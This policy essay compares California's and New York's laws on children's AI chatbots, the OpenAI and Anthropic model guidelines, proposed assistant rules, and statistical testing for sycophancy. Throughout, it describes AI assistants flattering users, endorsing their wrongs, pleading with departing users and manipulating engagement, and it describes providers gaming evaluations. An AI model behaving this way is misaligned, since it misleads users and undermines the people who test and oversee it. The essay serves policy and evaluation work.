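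| Largest civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |

Suppose a fifteen-year-old shows an assistant a history essay with an excellent opening and no conclusion. California's final wording allows the assistant to call the opening excellent. New York's probably does too, because flattery ordinarily means insincere or excessive praise. But a company facing a $25,000 penalty may decide it is safer never to praise a child.

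If the assistant calls the whole essay excellent, both laws apply. Under California's abandoned definition, a prosecutor would have had to show that the main purpose or effect of the praise was to increase engagement, which nobody can tell from one conversation. Under the final wording, a tester only has to compare the praise with the essay.

California's wording has a gap, however. Suppose the same pupil says that he has ignored a friend for a week, and the assistant assures him that he did nothing wrong. The assistant has not praised anything, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, this kind of endorsement made people less willing to apologise. New York's word "sycophancy" covers it better. A drafter should borrow California's test of proportion for praise and write a separate rule about taking the user's side in a dispute.

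### Objections to the two laws

Critics of both laws complain most about vagueness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that New York's law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, an employers' memo against an earlier version of the New York bill, gave the example of an AI tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." Legislators removed some of the provisions criticized in the memo, including a ban on words such as "I" and "me". The final law still bars personal opinions, so it is still unclear whether the tutor could legally say this.

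Supporters answered mainly by describing the harm. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy argued that companies choose to build sycophancy into their products, and that a flattering model has an incentive to deepen a teenager's despair. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country. These are reasons to regulate, but a company can't learn from them which sentences to avoid. The California trade groups more helpfully suggested prohibiting specific, identifiable conduct. SB 1119 does this in places, for example by targeting chatbots that claim a special understanding of a child.

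The second objection concerns free speech. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, warned that a vague ban on sycophancy invites censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The Assembly committee's staff replied that an AI system has no free speech rights, and that restricting it raises a constitutional problem only if doing so also restricts a human speaker. They cited the law professor Cass Sunstein and Justice Barrett, who has suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software makes more of the choices. They also cited a Florida judge's rejection of a free speech defence by the companion app Character.AI in a case over a boy's suicide. That case later settled without a final ruling.

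The staff added that the bill mostly covers "abhorrent content" for which a human adult would probably be liable. That is true of sexual messages to children but not of flattery, since no adult is liable for overpraising an essay. The analysis also quotes legal scholars who think a model may be a conduit for human speech if people carefully craft its output to express their own views. A company that writes detailed opinions into its model might therefore have a stronger free speech claim than one that lets the model's opinions emerge from training.

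Age checks are the third point of dispute. A New York company may provide the listed features only if it has checked the user's age by an approved method and does not know the user to be a minor. The Business Council objected that this forces adults to identify themselves and creates a store of sensitive data. The final law requires companies to delete the data immediately after the check, except for data that other laws require them to keep. Companies must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They may take a user's word for her age only if she says she is a minor.

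California's approach is less intrusive. Operators can rely on an age bracket that parents set on the child's phone or computer, or they can give every user most of the protections meant for children.

The memory limit is harder to defend. Suppose a child tells an assistant on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts, and on Tuesday asks for a biscuit recipe. In New York, the assistant apparently may not use what she told it about the allergy. The Business Council had called the twelve-hour limit arbitrary and warned that it would impair account preferences and accessibility features. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul defended the law by saying that chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health. But the memory clause restricts using the information, not storing it. A company could keep a record of the allergy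 that its assistant couldn't use, so the child would bear the privacy risk without the benefit.

California avoids this by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. The difference could also affect adults. If Nadia lived in New York and declined the age check, her assistant could not warn her in September about the warfarin she mentioned in March.

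### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

If Nadia accepts the age check, neither law protects her much. General consumer law still applies. Eight states relied on it when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that its chatbot had deceived adults. But most of what her assistant may do depends on documents that companies write for their own models.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as it stood at the end of 2025, and the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 largely agree on flattery. The *Model Spec* tells the model not to be sycophantic and to offer constructive criticism instead of indiscriminate praise. The constitution also rules out flattery, and it goes further on honesty by forbidding even the white lies that most people consider polite.

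The two documents also have similar rules on manipulation. The Model Spec forbids steering users towards an agenda by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. The constitution forbids exploiting people's psychological weaknesses. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. An assistant that recommends an insurer and hides the commission would violate both documents.

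The constitution addresses engagement more directly. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people come back because it helps them and not out of compulsion. The Model Spec treats engagement as a matter of dependence, and tells the model to support users' ties with other people.

Both documents mainly govern what a model writes in a conversation. They encourage it to volunteer useful information, which is relevant to a last-minute warning as the user leaves. They help less with notifications, because a product team usually decides when to send those. A provider could follow either document and still send the "weekly reflection" at bedtime. The rules for an assistant therefore have to bind the product team as well as the model.

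The two documents mostly rely on standards and examples for this, whereas New York relied on prohibitions. Their approach suits a capable model, but "engaging like a trusted friend" gives a tester little to measure, so a provider also needs more specific criteria.

### Four rules with exceptions and hard cases

The following rules are short enough to fit in an assistant's instructions. Each combines a bright line with a standard and would need a set of decided cases to go with it. The first deals with interruptions.

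> The assistant may make a sound or light up the screen only for a kind of alert the user asked for, or when waiting would probably be worse for her than the interruption. It may never do so to bring her back to the app. Between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. in her time zone, it stays silent unless she must act before morning to avoid harm.

The exception covers a fraud alert. A harder case is an email from the school at 9:40 p.m. saying that tomorrow's trip will leave at 7:30 instead of 8:30. Nobody is in danger, but Nadia's son would be upset to miss the coach, which will have left by eight o'clock. The assistant could show a silent message on her screen immediately and sound an alert at 6:30 a.m. if she hasn't seen it. The provider should record the decision, because it is unclear whether a missed school trip counts as "harm".

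The rule on private matters uses the test of whether the remembered detail changes the correct answer.

> The assistant does not mention a private matter that the user disclosed in an earlier conversation, or that it has inferred, unless the matter changes the correct answer to her current question. It never uses such a matter to sell her something or keep her talking. If she shows signs of danger, it may ask about those signs directly.

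Suppose Nadia said in January that her father was seriously ill, and in June she asks for a funny Father's Day message. His illness may well affect which message is best. But she may have asked for a joke because he likes jokes, and mentioning the illness could spoil a pleasant moment. The assistant can write the funny message, avoid jokes about old age and death, and also offer a gentler version without explaining why. This uses the remembered fact to improve the answer without making her think about the illness.

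A rule on refusals has to cover offers as well as goodbyes.

> When the user declines an offer or says she is leaving, the assistant accepts this in its next reply. It does not ask for a reason or make another offer with the same purpose, and the refusal stands until she reopens the subject. It may add one fact she needs before she goes, stated in full, and it may respond to signs of danger.

The hard cases are those where the user seems to reopen the subject without meaning to. Nadia turned down the paid plan in March. In August she asks the assistant to check a 200-page policy, but the free plan accepts only 50 pages at a time. Because her request exceeds that limit, the assistant should tell her about it, mention that the paid plan has a higher one, and explain how to split the file. If she then splits it into four parts, the assistant should not mention the paid plan again with each part.

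The last rule is about praise.

> The assistant praises only what it can point to, and no more strongly than the work supports. When the user asks for an assessment, it names the flaw most likely to defeat her purpose. When she asks for encouragement instead, it may leave out flaws but may not say anything false.

At 11 p.m., Nadia shows the assistant a speech for a friend's wedding the next day and asks, "Is this all right?" The speech is warm but slightly too long, and it gets the groom's name wrong. She might want an assessment or only reassurance. The assistant should correct the name either way, because the mistake would embarrass her and takes a second to fix. It can suggest one story to cut. It should not propose a new structure, which might have been good advice a week earlier but would only keep her up late now.

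### Turning the rules into tests

A tester needs two sets of conversations for each rule, one in which the assistant should hold back and one in which the exception applies. With only the first set, an assistant that forgets everything would pass every privacy test, even though it would never warn anyone about a peanut allergy. Similarly, an assistant could pass every flattery test by being discouraging about everything.

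To test an assistant's praise, the tester can take a sound insurance letter and make a second version without the request for payment. The assistant assesses each version many times. The user claims to have written the letter in half the trials and attributes it to a stranger in the other half. The assessment should change when the request for payment is missing, but not when the claimed author changes. If the assessments are more favorable when the user claims to be the author, the difference measures flattery.

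Memory has to be tested over several sessions. The tester mentions a fear and a prescription in the first session, then asks about travel insurance, painkillers and birthday cakes in later ones. Tests of refusals also need a history of earlier use. The farewell study used short conversations, but a provider can test what happens after simulated months of use, in the middle of a task, or when the user says only "right, bed". For interruptions, the tester should examine the notification system as well as the model, by replaying a month of events and recording which would have made the phone buzz and when.

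Public benchmarks help compare models from different companies. *DarkBench*, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025, uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative design, including sycophancy and attempts to keep the user attached. The ELEPHANT benchmark distinguishes kinds of social sycophancy. But both mostly examine single replies, so they can't show how an assistant responds when a user refuses for the tenth time, and neither covers pop-ups that the model did not write. Developers can also train on published prompts, deliberately or by accident. Under California's law, an operator that uses only public benchmarks in its risk assessment must justify doing no other evaluations.

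California will also require independent audits, the first by 2029 for products already available and then every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The Chamber of Commerce objected that auditors need clear standards, and that nobody can reliably measure a chatbot's effect on a particular child. That is a good argument for auditing conduct as well as effects, because an auditor can establish that a chatbot pleaded with a child even though they may not be able to tell whether the plea did harm.

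Someone must then have the authority to act on a bad result. In a December 2025 letter that the Assembly committee quotes, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions and to make named executives responsible for sycophancy. OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts shows why this authority matters.

### Why usage time and approval are poor measures

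Time spent with an assistant is an unreliable measure because it rises both when the assistant is useful and when it is hard to leave. It can also fall because the assistant works well, such as when it gets a letter right the first time. The farewell study also showed that people may stay longer without enjoying the conversation more. Approval is unreliable too, because the sycophancy experiments found that people can prefer replies that distort their judgement.

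An invented comparison shows how time spent and approval can both mislead. Two versions of an assistant each help with 1,000 insurance letters. With version A, people spend 15 minutes on average, 84 per cent approve, and the insurer settles 750 of the claims without asking for more information. Version B praises incomplete letters and keeps suggesting new drafts. People spend 22 minutes with it on average and 91 per cent approve, but the insurer settles only 640 of the claims without asking for more information. A provider that looked only at time and approval would release version B.

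The number of claims settled is a better measure because the assistant can't raise it directly by praising users or pleading with them. Where there is no such outcome to count, the provider can ask users some weeks later whether they would spend the time that way again. It can also switch off a feature for a random tenth of users and compare their answers with everyone else's. If users who never receive the "weekly reflection" are just as satisfied with how they spent their time, the feature probably wasn't for their benefit.

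Usage time can still be useful as a warning or a limit. California's default limits for children, for example, don't require a definition of manipulation, but they treat time spent flirting the same as time spent on algebra. TechNet, a technology trade group, made this objection on behalf of a 17-year-old who uses a general assistant for school work. For an adult, a sudden rise in usage time is better treated as a reason to read some conversations than as proof of a problem.

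### What 300 clean goodbyes prove

Suppose a tester runs 300 goodbyes and the assistant accepts every one. This does not show that it never pleads. If *p* is the true probability that it fails on any one goodbye, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, this comes to about 0.049, so an assistant that fails once in a hundred goodbyes would pass the test slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who sees no failures can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. More generally, the upper limit after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

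At a million goodbyes a day, a failure rate just under 1 per cent could mean up to 10,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. To support an upper limit of 100 failures a day, or one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 goodbyes without a failure. Software can run that many, which is an advantage over any test with human volunteers. If the assistant fails once in 300 goodbyes, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

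The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. If the tester wrote 30 goodbyes and ran each one ten times, the assistant may respond in nearly the same way each time it sees the same goodbye. In the worst case, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent. Adding new situations is then more useful than repeating old ones.

A low average failure rate can also hide a group of users whom the assistant treats badly. Suppose 2 per cent of goodbyes come from people who have confided in the assistant for months. A random sample of 300 goodbyes would include about six of theirs, and even if the assistant passed all six, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent for this group. A plea to stay is most likely to hurt these people, so the tester should run a separate sample of 300 goodbyes for them.

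Reading 30,000 replies by hand is impractical, so another language model usually marks them, and it makes mistakes too. If people check its marking on a sample that includes known failures and find that it catches only 80 per cent of them, then 300 replies with nothing flagged support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Finally, a provider that runs every test honestly can still pass a flawed assistant by testing many versions. Suppose it tries 20 versions, each of which pleads with 1 per cent of departing users, and releases the first to get through 300 goodbyes without pleading. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. The provider should therefore record every version it tested and retest the chosen one on goodbyes that were not used to select it.
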